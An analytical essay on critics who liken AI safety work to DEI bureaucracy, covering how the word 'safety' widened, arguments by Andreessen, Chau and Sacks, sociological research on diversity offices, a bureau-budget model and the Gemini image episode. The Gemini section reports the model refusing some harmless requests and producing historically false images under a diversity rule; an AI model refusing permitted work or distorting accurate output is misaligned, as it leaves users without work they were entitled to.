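# The comparison of AI safety to a DEI bureaucracy: the critics' arguments and the replies

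## What the comparison claims

Some critics of AI safety liken it to the administration of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning the offices, staff, training and reporting that organisations use to pursue those aims. Most of these critics belong to the American right or invest in technology. Between them they describe offices with vague mandates, staff whose jobs depend on finding problems, and rules that keep growing. Whether the description fits depends a good deal on which work they mean, because since 2023 people have used "AI safety" for several kinds of work that used to have separate names.

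In its narrow sense, AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, especially catastrophes and a loss of human control over the systems. It includes alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI ethics is work on bias, unfairness, loss of privacy and other social harms from systems already in use, such as a lending model that gives applicants lower scores because of their skin colour. Trust and safety departments at internet companies write and enforce rules on what users may post or generate.

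People in AI ethics and people in alignment have often distrusted each other. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the ethics camp to research on algorithmic bias and to critical theory, and the alignment camp to control theory and a community preoccupied with human extinction. Alignment researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build an AI that nobody can control, while ethics researchers put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. The disagreement was evident in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long focused on existential risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harm the industry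 was already doing. Yet both camps favour stronger regulation and impact assessments (written reviews of a system's possible harms), so a critic who dislikes the paperwork has some reason to group them together.

Several kinds of organisation do AI safety work. AI companies have their own teams. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a "superalignment" team that researched how to control very powerful models, and a separate trust and safety team whose work was closer to policing. Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes. Nonprofit evaluators such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) test companies' models from outside. Grant-makers pay for much of the rest, and many of them have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. The best known is Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funded.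 By the summer of 2024 it had given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped to draft a California AI bill, according to an article quoted in From the New World, the newsletter of the activist Brian Chau.

These bodies are small compared with the industry they watch. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The critics are worried about growth, though, so the bodies' current size does not rebut their argument.

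### How "safety" came to cover all of it

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, a 2024 report, begins its history about ten years earlier, when researchers used "AI safety" to refer to the danger that an advanced AI would develop aims hostile to humanity. Then police forces, lenders and employers began using AI, and social researchers warned about bias. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies had chatbots that could repeat lies and abuse from the internet. Retraining the models would have taken months and cost a lot of money, so the companies added "guardrails", patches that reduced the bias, falsehood and hate speech in the output. The patches worked unevenly. A company that wanted its image generator to stop drawing only white professionals could overcorrect and get Black founding fathers, as Google did with its Gemini model. Axios reported that people on the right took such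 results as proof that the big companies' AI was "woke".

By then the merger had reached official mandates and organisation charts. In March 2024, Albergotti (2024) reported in Semafor, in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that the mandate of the new US AI Safety Institute ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills. Google had just moved 90% of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into Trust and Safety. President Biden's executive order on AI had already combined protections in housing, work and education with technical protocols for the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press interpreted the order and a speech by Vice President Harris as ordinary coalition politics, in which rival interest groups could unite around the phrase "safe AI".

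People disagree about who stretched the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti he guessed that the bias researchers were widening it to kill off efforts against extinction. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said instead that academics and trust and safety teams did the founding work with a broad definition, and that Britain's institute then tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems. In July 2023, she and the philosopher Seth Lazar had argued for a broad definition in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), noting that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with present harm.

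Engineers have a third starting point, which creates difficulties for both sides. In the standards that govern industrial machinery and cars, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compared current usage with that definition. They borrowed the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how words for harm, such as "bullying", come to cover milder and different cases. They argue that "safety" has spread sideways to include systemic injustice, and downwards to include lesser harms to mental wellbeing. But they count existential risk as a sideways extension too. Critics who treat extinction research as the true and original meaning of "safety", and everything else as an intrusion, are therefore relying on how one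 small community uses the word. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the widening is good or bad on balance, and they attribute much of it to the technology, which can do harm that older machines could not.

Several people close to extinction research wanted it to have a separate name from other AI concerns. Yudkowsky said that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly needed different names. Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to police discrimination, retrain the unemployed and cut carbon emissions. Britain's institute later replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* linked the change partly to a perception that "safety" had come to include partisan subjects such as emotional harm.

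The explicit link to DEI in Albergotti's report came from Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund and author of the newsletter Pirate Wires. Solana called the "purposeful confusion of terms" absurd. He said that reducing a risk to human civilisation was obviously different from asking whether an image generator draws enough car mechanics in headscarves. But "that confusion of terms benefits people obsessed with the DEI stuff", whom he described as "very good at navigating bureaucracies". Solana was accusing DEI advocates of using a term that belonged to other people to protect themselves, which is nearly the opposite of saying that extinction research is a kind of DEI.

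### What the critics have said, and about whom

Others have come closer to the full comparison, mostly in manifestos, newsletters and podcasts, but each makes only part of it. The oldest part is the complaint about money. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), a June essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, took Prohibition as its model, since sincere "Baptists" and profiteering "Bootleggers" had both backed the ban on alcohol. Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers were a "whole profession" who are "paid to be doomers". He also warned against letting the "thought police" suppress AI, and Fortune used the warning in its headline, *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (2023). In October he published a second manifesto, which attacked both social responsibility and trust and safety (Fortune, 2023).

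Chau brought diversity into the argument in 2024. The manifesto of his lobbying group, Alliance for the Future, quoted a person close to Google's "safety architecture" who said that diversity took up about half of the team's engineering hours. The manifesto blamed government policy, saying that Google's paper on Gemini cited Biden's order as a motive for its content rules. But in the passage the manifesto quotes, Google wrote only that it had chosen outside groups for their expertise in areas listed in the order and other documents. Later that year, during the fight over the California bill, Chau wrote in his newsletter that AI safety had become "nebulous on purpose" and defined it as "the fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI", but he did not mention DEI. A commentary in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, grouped AI safety with DEI, urging Donald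 Trump to ban the equity, "algorithmic justice" and "AI safety" goals, audits and nonprofits tied to Biden's order.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, came closest to making the whole comparison in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, an episode of the All-In podcast from late May 2025 that survives in a rough automatic transcript. He described Biden's order as a hundred pages of burdensome regulation that promoted AI safety, carried DEI provisions and "led to woke AI". He said the EA-funded groups were near-copies of one another, with the same people under different titles and the same source of money. He called frightening the public a "tried and true tactic" of people who want to give the government more power. His remarks thus covered the ideology, the redundant offices and the interest in alarm, but he did not say that safety research works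 the way a DEI office does, and he granted "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control. By November 2025 he was calling the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that he blamed it, and a plot worth $1 billion, for the public's distrust of AI.

In 2026 the critics' language became harsher and their targets changed. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* attacked Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff founded over safety concerns. The pseudonymous amuse, in *Why Beating China on AI Means Nothing If We Lose to Wokeness*, attacked alignment itself, calling it "delegated moral governance by a tiny demographic". In September, *Woke Elitists Won't Save Us From AI* (Welborn, 2026), on the conservative site HotAir, reposted a blogger's attack on a plan by Anthropic's chief executive,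 Dario Amodei. The plan would give employee-like access to AI companies to evaluators such as METR, which works on catastrophic risk. "Woke" has become a word for a class of people here, since the post complains that Amodei picked his friends and doesn't discuss race, sex or diversity training.

### Four claims and what would test them

Four separate claims run through these statements, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

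One claim is that AI safety work advances a political programme. Surveys and audits that find a left-leaning slant in chatbots offer some support, but the slant could come from the text a model learned from or from the people who rated its answers. Stronger evidence would trace the slant to instructions from safety staff or to a legal requirement. The claim would be weaker if models leaned the same way before any safety training, or if most safety work concerned things like biological weapons, on which left and right hardly differ.

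Another complaint is that AI laws will create a permanent compliance industry of auditors, consultants and reporting officers. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, drew the parallel with DEI in 2024, in an argument about discrimination law rather than catastrophic risk. Some on the left share the worry about paperwork. Tech Policy Press warned that the "safe AI" coalition could entrench policy in bureaucracy, while AI Now Institute, which belongs to the ethics camp, sees talk of "superfluous bureaucracy" as an attack on regulation itself. The relevant evidence is how many posts and filings a law creates, what they cost, whether they outlast their usefulness, and whether anyone changes an AI system because of them. Sociologists use the term "symbolic compliance" for offices and paperwork that show obedience to a rule but change nothing. If firms can comply with a law using their existing staff,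 or a legislature later trims it, that is evidence against the complaint.

Critics, including Elon Musk, also describe the companies' own safety departments as window-dressing or as a brake on useful work. These descriptions conflict, because a department with no power cannot delay much. A company's record would show which, if either, is accurate, including the releases that safety staff delayed or altered, the objections that executives overruled, and what happened to its products after it disbanded a safety team. If a department delayed a model over a danger that outsiders later confirmed, neither description would fit. Suspicion of corporate safety talk also extends beyond the political right. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) treats it as an artefact of power.

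Andreessen claimed that funders and staff need the alarm to continue, and the dispute over METR depends on whether that is true. Even Leicht, a sympathetic writer, says in *The Flood* that a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington are about to receive a great deal of new money and have "every incentive to guard their turf". To show that this incentive distorts the warnings, critics would need evidence such as warnings that stay just as loud when the facts improve, or evaluators who never publish a reassuring result. Similar warnings from people with no salary or grant at stake, or with money to lose by giving them, would be evidence against distortion. Andreessen's evidence was weak in at least one place. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs followed a link in the passage about people "paid to attack AI" and found a project by researchers already at Stanford, who reported many benefits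 of AI along with some causes for concern. Sacks thought the people he was attacking believed in the danger "all the time". Motive cannot decide whether a danger is real, and Andreessen conceded this when he wrote that the arguments still had to be considered on their merits.

Critics use all four claims to argue for a further one, mandate expansion, which means that a body's tasks or powers grow beyond those it was set up with. A political programme would give safety bodies a reason to seek a wider role, and compliance law would make them permanent. A department that cannot show results has no obvious point at which its work is finished, and people whose income depends on alarm have little reason to say that it is. The inference is plausible but loose, since a department that exists for show may never acquire any power. Testing it means comparing a body's founding documents with its later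 ones and counting the tasks it dropped as well as those it added. The cause of any growth also matters. An institute might take on cyberattacks because models have learned to carry them out, or workforce skills because a coalition wanted them in the text. Both enlarge its mandate, but only the second resembles what the critics have in mind.

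## How diversity offices grew, and what research says about them

Critics who liken AI safety bodies to diversity offices rely on an account of how those offices began and why they grew. Sociologists wrote most of that account, and many of them thought the offices did too little for women and minorities. Writers on the right have since adopted parts of this history and drawn the opposite conclusion.

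### A vague law and the people who filled it in

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal for American employers to discriminate by "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", but Congress did not clearly define discrimination. Employers could not tell from the text whether an aptitude test or a habit of promoting the foreman's friends was lawful. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying how employers responded to this ambiguity. Her theory of "legal endogeneity" holds that the organisations a law regulates end up defining much of what it requires.

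Her account starts with the kind of law that allows this. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a podcast episode on her work, lists three features of such a law: it is ambiguous, it constrains an organisation's procedures, and it is weakly enforced. Civil rights law had all three. An employer can't be sure how to comply with such a law but needs to look as if it is trying.

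So employers took steps they could point to, opening equal opportunity offices, writing grievance procedures and formalising discipline and promotion. Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organisations over time and found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had created a climate in which arbitrary management looked illegitimate, which helped to spread due process at work. Once one employer's procedure had survived a legal challenge, or avoided one, others had good reason to copy it.

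*Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), by the sociologist Frank Dobbin, describes how personnel professionals decided what the new offices would do. Military contractors were the first to create special posts, after President Kennedy's affirmative action order of 1961, because they feared losing government business. Their personnel managers shared ideas through professional associations, and some became consultants. Dobbin told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that personnel managers, and later human resources managers, had done "most of the work of defining discrimination". Opponents of the Civil Rights Act had unintentionally helped them, because weakening the Act left firms free to write their own policies.

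The managers introduced their programmes in waves. In the 1970s they formalised hiring and promotion to limit bias by individual bosses. When Ronald Reagan threatened to end affirmative action in the 1980s, they recast their work as diversity management. As more women entered human resources, the profession began to address sexual harassment and work-family balance. In 1993, Dobbin, John Sutton, Meyer and Scott found in data from 279 organisations that equal opportunity law had driven the spread of formal promotion systems after 1964. Dobbin also observed that many of these policies put process above outcomes, so a programme could flourish whether or not it produced measurable results.

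Courts complete the mechanism Edelman describes, because judges deciding whether an employer discriminated often have to guess at its motive, and a written policy with an office behind it looks like evidence of good faith. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring when the judge inferred fair treatment from the presence of a policy or office without examining whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period, and was most likely when the employee had little power and the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as intent.

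Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how often judges deferred to employers' policies and offices, and how this affected employees' cases. In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Each policy or office that a judge deferred to cut the odds of an employee winning even a partial victory by about two-thirds, nearly as much as a ruling that the employer's policy had passed a proper examination.

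An employer's harassment policy might need to contain very little to satisfy a court. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee complained that her supervisor had harassed her. The employer's policy told victims to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in her case was the alleged harasser, and promised no protection against retaliation. The judge acknowledged the flaw in the reporting procedure but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

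Krieger and colleagues found that the pattern remained when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so it is hard to explain as conservative judges citing employers' policies to justify decisions they had already made. But the researchers coded how judges reasoned and had no independent way of knowing which employers had discriminated, so the study cannot show how many of these rulings were wrong.

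Edelman brought the argument together in a book, *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016). She complained that employers had found an easy way to protect themselves from a law meant to restrain them.

### Hanania's political version

Richard Hanania, a political writer on the right, starts from the same vague law in *The Origins of Woke* (2023) but makes a very different complaint. He argues that much of what conservatives call "woke" culture in business comes from civil rights law as officials and judges extended it after 1964. Government contractors had to write affirmative action plans. The doctrine of disparate impact allowed courts to find a hiring test unlawful because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Harassment law made employers responsible for what their staff said to one another. Employers couldn't be sure where the limits lay, so cautious firms hired more specialists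 and restricted more speech than the law required.

Because he thinks government built the system, he proposes that a president and sympathetic judges dismantle much of it without first winning an argument about culture. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the 1965 order that had imposed affirmative action on contractors, and in April he told federal agencies to reduce their enforcement of disparate impact.

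Hanania and Edelman agree on much of the history but disagree about what the offices did. She thought employers used them to avoid change, while he thinks they imposed an ideology. His legal explanation accounts better for the offices' origins than for their later growth. The main doctrines he blames were in place by the early 1990s, but the largest burst of diversity hiring came in 2020, without any comparable new federal statute. Some employers also adopted affirmative action plans that the law didn't require. In a sample of private workplaces that three sociologists studied in 2006, 20% of those that had never held a federal contract had written affirmative action plans, and 7% of contractors had never had one.

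### Whether the offices changed anything

Edelman drew on an older idea about organisations in general. In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that much of an organisation's formal structure exists because outsiders expect to see it. The usual explanation was that formal structure coordinates people, but many departments and rules seemed to contribute little to an organisation's work. A school or company with the expected offices looks modern and responsible, which helps it attract money, staff and official approval, whether or not the offices make it more efficient.

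Employees who followed every rule might get less done, so organisations keep the formal structure, let people work much as before, and avoid inspecting the results too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. University departments, for example, gave up the old-boy system and now advertise their jobs openly, but department heads still ask their friends for leads.

If diversity offices were decoupled in this way, they should have had little effect on who got promoted. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) tested this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* They surveyed private employers about which diversity programmes they had used since 1971 and when they had adopted them, and matched the answers to the annual workforce reports that employers file with the federal government. The final sample had 708 workplaces and 16,265 yearly observations, ending in 2002. Their model compared each workplace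 with itself over time, which removed any fixed difference between employers who cared about diversity and those who did not. It also controlled for nationwide changes from year to year, workplace size and the supply of workers.

Kalev and colleagues measured changes in the odds that a manager came from a given group. The table gives their estimates, with a dash where they found no statistically clear change.

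| Programme | Workplaces using it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | 39% | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | 19% | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | 19% | +8% | – | −9% |
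| Mentoring programmes | 11% | – | +24% | – |

The programmes at the top all made a particular person or group answerable for progress. A diversity officer or committee could look at the numbers each year and ask a department why they had not changed. Training gave managers information and left them to act on it themselves. Kalev and colleagues concluded that assigning responsibility worked more broadly than trying to correct managers' biases or reduce the isolation of women and minorities. Training and evaluations also worked better in firms where someone was responsible for progress.

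These are changes in odds, and the changes in actual shares were smaller. At the average workplace that set up a diversity committee, black women rose from 1.4% of managers to an estimated 1.8%, and white women from 23.0% to 26.2%. "Management" in the federal data covers every job above first-line supervisor, so the study cannot show whether anyone became an executive. The researchers also did not assign programmes at random, so an employer might have appointed a diversity officer just as it was about to change for some other reason. The results held, though, when they added a proxy for such unobserved events and when they compared only employers that eventually adopted a given programme.

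Full-time diversity staff and committees, which most resemble the bureaucracy that critics describe, had some of the clearest effects. This is evidence against the view that diversity offices existed only for show, but the study also supports part of that suspicion. Training was the most popular programme that the government did not require, and far more workplaces offered it than employed diversity staff, although it did little or nothing for the people it was supposed to help. Firms seem to have done a lot of what was easiest to display. Outside pressure mattered too. Discrimination lawsuits and federal compliance reviews were followed by gains in the share of women or black people in management, while holding a government contract did not by itself raise it.

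These findings don't settle whether the offices were worth having, because someone who objects to managing a workforce by race and sex will object more to an office that succeeds at it.

### The bureau that wants a bigger budget

Sociologists explained why organisations create offices, and the economist William Niskanen tried to explain why those offices would grow too large. His model, in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), has two parties, a legislature that pays for a service and a bureau that is its only supplier. The head of the bureau wants a large budget because salary, reputation and power tend to come with one. The legislature knows roughly what the service is worth to it but not what it costs to produce. The bureau can therefore offer a set amount of output for a total budget, which the legislature must accept or refuse as a whole.

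Suppose the service is inspections, and a bureau carries out *Q* of them. Their total benefit, in thousands of dollars, is 100*Q* − *Q*², so each inspection is worth a little less than the one before. Each costs 60, so the total cost is 60*Q*.

A legislature that knew all this would buy inspections until the benefit of one more, 100 − 2*Q*, fell to its cost of 60. That happens at 20 inspections, which have a total benefit of 1,600 and cost 1,200, leaving the public 400 better off.

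The bureau wants the largest budget it can justify. It can keep expanding until total cost equals total benefit, because the legislature would still rather have the whole package than nothing. That happens at 40 inspections, where the benefit (100*Q* − *Q*²) and the cost (60*Q*) are both 2,400. The bureau has doubled its output and its budget, and the public's gain of 400 has disappeared. The last inspection costs 60 and is worth only about 20, but the legislature can't refuse it separately.

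In the model, a bureau can also receive more money than its work requires. If an inspection cost only 40, the best number of inspections would be 30, but the bureau would aim for 50, where the total benefit peaks at 2,500. The inspections would cost 2,000, and the bureau could spend the remaining 500 on comfortable offices or surplus staff.

Economists and political scientists have challenged nearly every assumption in Niskanen's model. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger pointed out in 1974 that an official may care less about the total budget than about the money left after paying for the work, which he can spend as he likes. In the first example, such an official would carry out the efficient 20 inspections, charge 1,600 and keep the 400 surplus. The taxpayer still loses, but the bureau does not take on extra tasks. Niskanen later accepted that it was better to assume officials care about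 this surplus.

Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in 1983 that Niskanen's model gave the legislature almost nothing to do. Real legislators can hide how much they are willing to pay, demand prices for different amounts of work, hold hearings and find another supplier. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that officials seek to maximize their budgets. He argued that senior officials often prefer a small, prestigious office close to power and are happy to hand routine work, with its large budgets and staff, to someone else. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that an American federal agency's growth was weakly linked to its employees' salaries.

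A diversity office inside a company fits Niskanen's model only in part. The chief executive does not have to accept a single package, and can hire a consultant instead or close the office. But it is hard for the chief executive to estimate the value of avoiding a discrimination lawsuit, and the specialists who estimate the risk may be the people asking for the budget. This gap in information is probably the most useful part of the model. When the person funding an office can check the price and value of each additional unit of work, an official who wants a larger office may not get one.

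### When the problem becomes rarer

An office could also keep growing because its staff find more of the problem they are looking for. In a 2016 article, Nick Haslam traced what he called concept creep through six concepts in psychology: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Fearnley and Habli later applied the idea to the word "safety".

For example, researchers first used "bullying" to mean children repeatedly and deliberately mistreating a weaker child. Later writers extended it to adults at work and to messages online. Some also relaxed the requirements that the behaviour be repeated or intended, so milder conduct also counted. Haslam did not treat every such change as a mistake, since a wider concept may help people recognise real suffering they used to ignore. It may also encourage them to see ordinary unpleasantness as injury.

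Critics whom Kalev and colleagues cite complained that trainers had also stretched the term "diversity" to cover parents and smokers, groups that federal civil rights law did not protect. Krieger and colleagues mention diversity of dress style. The wider meaning gave trainers more to talk about, but a broader mandate can weaken an office's original work, and here it drew attention away from the race and sex discrimination that the law addressed.

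Haslam's article was a history of definitions and could not show why people widened them. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested one possible cause in seven experiments, published in *Science* in 2018. In the simplest, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end throughout for one group, while for another that share started at half and fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

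The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common, and when they told participants to be consistent and offered them money for it. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, participants counted fewer shades as blue.

The team then tested more social judgments. Participants viewed 800 computer-generated faces, and as threatening faces became rarer, they began to classify milder faces as threatening. Another group read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided which ones an ethics committee should allow. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

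The ethics experiment comes closest to office work. A critic of bureaucracy could cite it to show how a reviewer might sincerely report that a problem was as bad as ever while the serious cases disappeared. But the participants had no department to defend and no career that depended on finding violations. The experiments suggest that people can widen a category without any self-interest, so a widening definition is poor evidence of a bad motive.

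People do not always widen a category as examples become rarer. In a 2021 study, Wanyi Lyu, Levari and colleagues told some participants whether each answer was right. Participants without this feedback widened the category, while those with it tended to err in the other direction and miss rare examples. Real offices also differ in the feedback they get. A safety inspector may learn whether a machine later failed, but a reviewer of ambiguous remarks may never receive an answer that everyone accepts. Better feedback can also lead people to overlook a danger because they seldom see it.

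### Hiring after 2020, and the cuts

Kalev and colleagues noted that between 1971 and 2002, employers rarely discontinued any of the programmes in their study. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, companies promised to do more about race. The job site Indeed reported that its postings for diversity jobs rose 123% between May and September of that year. LinkedIn found that the number of chief diversity officers grew by about 169% between 2019 and 2022.

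The reversal began well before Trump returned to the White House. By mid-2023, diversity job postings on Indeed had fallen 44% in a year, as technology companies cut staff of many kinds. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, and employers began to worry that their own programmes might attract lawsuits. Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data, counted more than 20,000 DEI jobs in the United States at a peak in early 2023 and about 17,500 by early 2025, a fall of roughly an eighth. Even at the peak, only about one American job in 8,000 was in DEI.

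State laws in Texas and Florida led public universities there to close their diversity offices. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump ordered federal agencies to end their DEI offices and posts. The University of Michigan, which had run one of the country's most ambitious diversity programmes, announced that March that it would close its central diversity office.

Counts of job titles probably exaggerate the retreat, because some employers replaced "diversity" with words such as "belonging" or moved the work into human resources, much as personnel managers had renamed affirmative action in the 1980s. Still, the closures are hard to reconcile with the claim that bureaucracies always protect themselves. Employers expanded the offices while they saw them as protection against lawsuits and bad publicity, then cut them once money was tighter and the offices had become a legal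 and political risk.

### When to expect a self-expanding office

Together, these findings give reason to expect an office to keep expanding its own work under the following conditions, none of which is enough on its own.

- The law or founding mandate names a harm without defining it, and officials enforce it weakly.
- Courts, regulators or the public accept an office and its paperwork as proof of good conduct without checking results.
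- Specialists whose careers depend on the work also decide what compliance requires.
- Whoever pays cannot judge the cost or value of additional work, and has no other supplier to compare.
- Staff gain pay, status or influence when the office takes on more tasks.
- Serious cases become rare, and reviewers get no reliable feedback on the borderline ones.
- Closing the office would cost its parent organisation more, in legal risk or reputation, than keeping it.

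## The claim that "safety" carries a political programme

Some critics think AI safety has much the same subject as diversity offices, which dealt with race and sex at work. They say people with progressive views on speech and identity have written those views into chatbots and called the result safety, a word few people will oppose. The worry deserves consideration even from people who share those views, because a handful of companies decide what hundreds of millions of people can get an assistant to write, and no electorate approved the rules. Users who are refused usually can't tell whether the reason is a law, a company policy or a mistake.

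### From social media to AI

Andreessen, who joined Facebook's board in 2008, based his version of the argument on what he had seen there. In the June 2023 essay, he conceded that no platform can allow everything, since every country bans some content and nearly everyone wants child pornography and incitement to violence removed. But he argued that once a company has a system for removing the worst material, officials and pressure groups will demand that it remove more and more. He said the same demands about hate speech, misinformation and "algorithmic bias" had now moved to AI. He thought the consequences there would be worse because he expected people to eventually do almost everything through AI.

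In 2023, Andreessen claimed that the concerns had moved and that their supporters belonged to the same coastal elite, but not that trust and safety staff had changed jobs. He came closer to a claim about staff in December 2024, when he told the journalist Bari Weiss that "large sets of people" at AI companies write the policies and encode them in the models. He said the companies "were born woke" and that most of their employees agreed with that side of politics. The remarks UnHerd reported include no names or numbers. A count of former content moderators at AI companies would be a fair test of his theory.

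Andreessen's account also contains the main reply to critics who condemn the whole field, which is that the people who fear extinction and the people who want speech controls are different groups. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, he said that a movement for speech controls had "hijacked" the people who feared extinction, who were so frustrated that they had started calling their own cause "AI notkilleveryoneism". He mistakenly treated "alignment" as the speech controllers' word. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which was worried about extinction, had put "aligning superintelligence" in the title of its research agenda in 2014. But he was right that the two groups were distinct. Alan Jacobs, in his notes on Andreessen's essay, objected that the people worried about AI were clearly not the ones who wanted speech codes, and remarked that Yudkowsky "ain't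 exactly woke".

The hostility was mutual. In the week Andreessen published his essay, Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who leads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told an audience in Berlin that there was "no evidence" that a malevolent superintelligence was approaching. She saw the warnings as a diversion from bias, disinformation and surveillance. Meyer (2023) noted in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* that Andreessen partly agreed with such critics of the industry, because he too called the extinction argument unscientific and suspected that it would help big companies.

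This public quarrel makes a single hidden plan unlikely. It is weaker evidence against an alliance of convenience, since factions that dislike each other often vote together. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described the two camps as part of a diverse coalition under Biden and thought Trump's return had pushed both aside.

### Black founding fathers

The critics' best evidence came from Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024 Google let users generate pictures of people with it. Within weeks they were posting its images of Black founding fathers and of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google suspended the feature on 22 February.

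The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known failures of image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to work for users all over the world, so it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but it had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

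Such tuning addresses a real defect, because a model trained on pictures from the internet tends to draw professionals as white. Instead of retraining the model, a company can change each request before the model receives it. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a similar remedy for its DALL-E 2 image generator, which applied when a user asked for a person without specifying race or gender. Under such a rule, a request for "a firefighter" might produce a plausible picture of an Asian woman, but a request for "an American senator in 1800" produces a historically false picture.

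Andreessen called the result "100% intentional". He was right about the variety, since somebody at Google decided that pictures should show it. The historical errors look accidental, because Google withdrew the feature in embarrassment. But Google tested the product for offence and still missed the images of Black Nazis, so it probably checked for only one kind of offence.

The episode's relevance to safety depends on how the word is defined. The rule on representation came out of AI ethics, and nobody designed it to prevent a catastrophe. But critics had a basis for connecting it to safety, because Raghavan described it alongside the measures against violent and sexual images, as part of the same tuning of the product.

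### Sacks and the "DEI layer"

In November 2025 David Sacks used the Gemini images in a broader argument on a podcast produced by Andreessen's firm. According to a machine transcript, StationLM's *David Sacks on AI, Crypto, and America's Technology Future* (2026), he began with laws on algorithmic discrimination, which is unequal treatment or results for legally protected groups when an automated system helps to make a decision. His main example was Colorado's law. As he read these laws, a model's developer could be liable if a business used the model's output in a decision that had a disparate impact on a protected group, even if the output was true. He argued that because the developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, its only protection is to build a "DEI layer" that predicts which answers might have such an impact and then withholds or distorts them.

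Sacks thought the phrase "woke AI" trivialised the danger. DeSoto's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him as preferring "Orwellian AI", which "rewrites history in real time" for the people in power. Sacks also predicted that companies would extend their social media trust and safety apparatus to AI.

The reasoning about liability is plausible, since the employers Edelman studied behaved in much this way when they could not tell what civil rights law required. But the Gemini images are not an example of it, because Google withdrew them about three months before Colorado's governor signed the law. Sacks also blamed Biden's executive order, which he said contained about 20 pages of DEI language, but the passage Chau's group quoted from Google's paper does not establish that link.

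The argument also does not apply to research on catastrophic risk. Laws on discriminatory lending and rules against giving instructions for growing a virus address separate problems, and a rule about viruses gives a developer no reason to falsify a portrait of George Washington. Sacks treated the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence as a separate error, and in the podcast he linked it to a strategy by Anthropic to win regulation that would hurt its competitors.

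### What the order against "woke AI" requires

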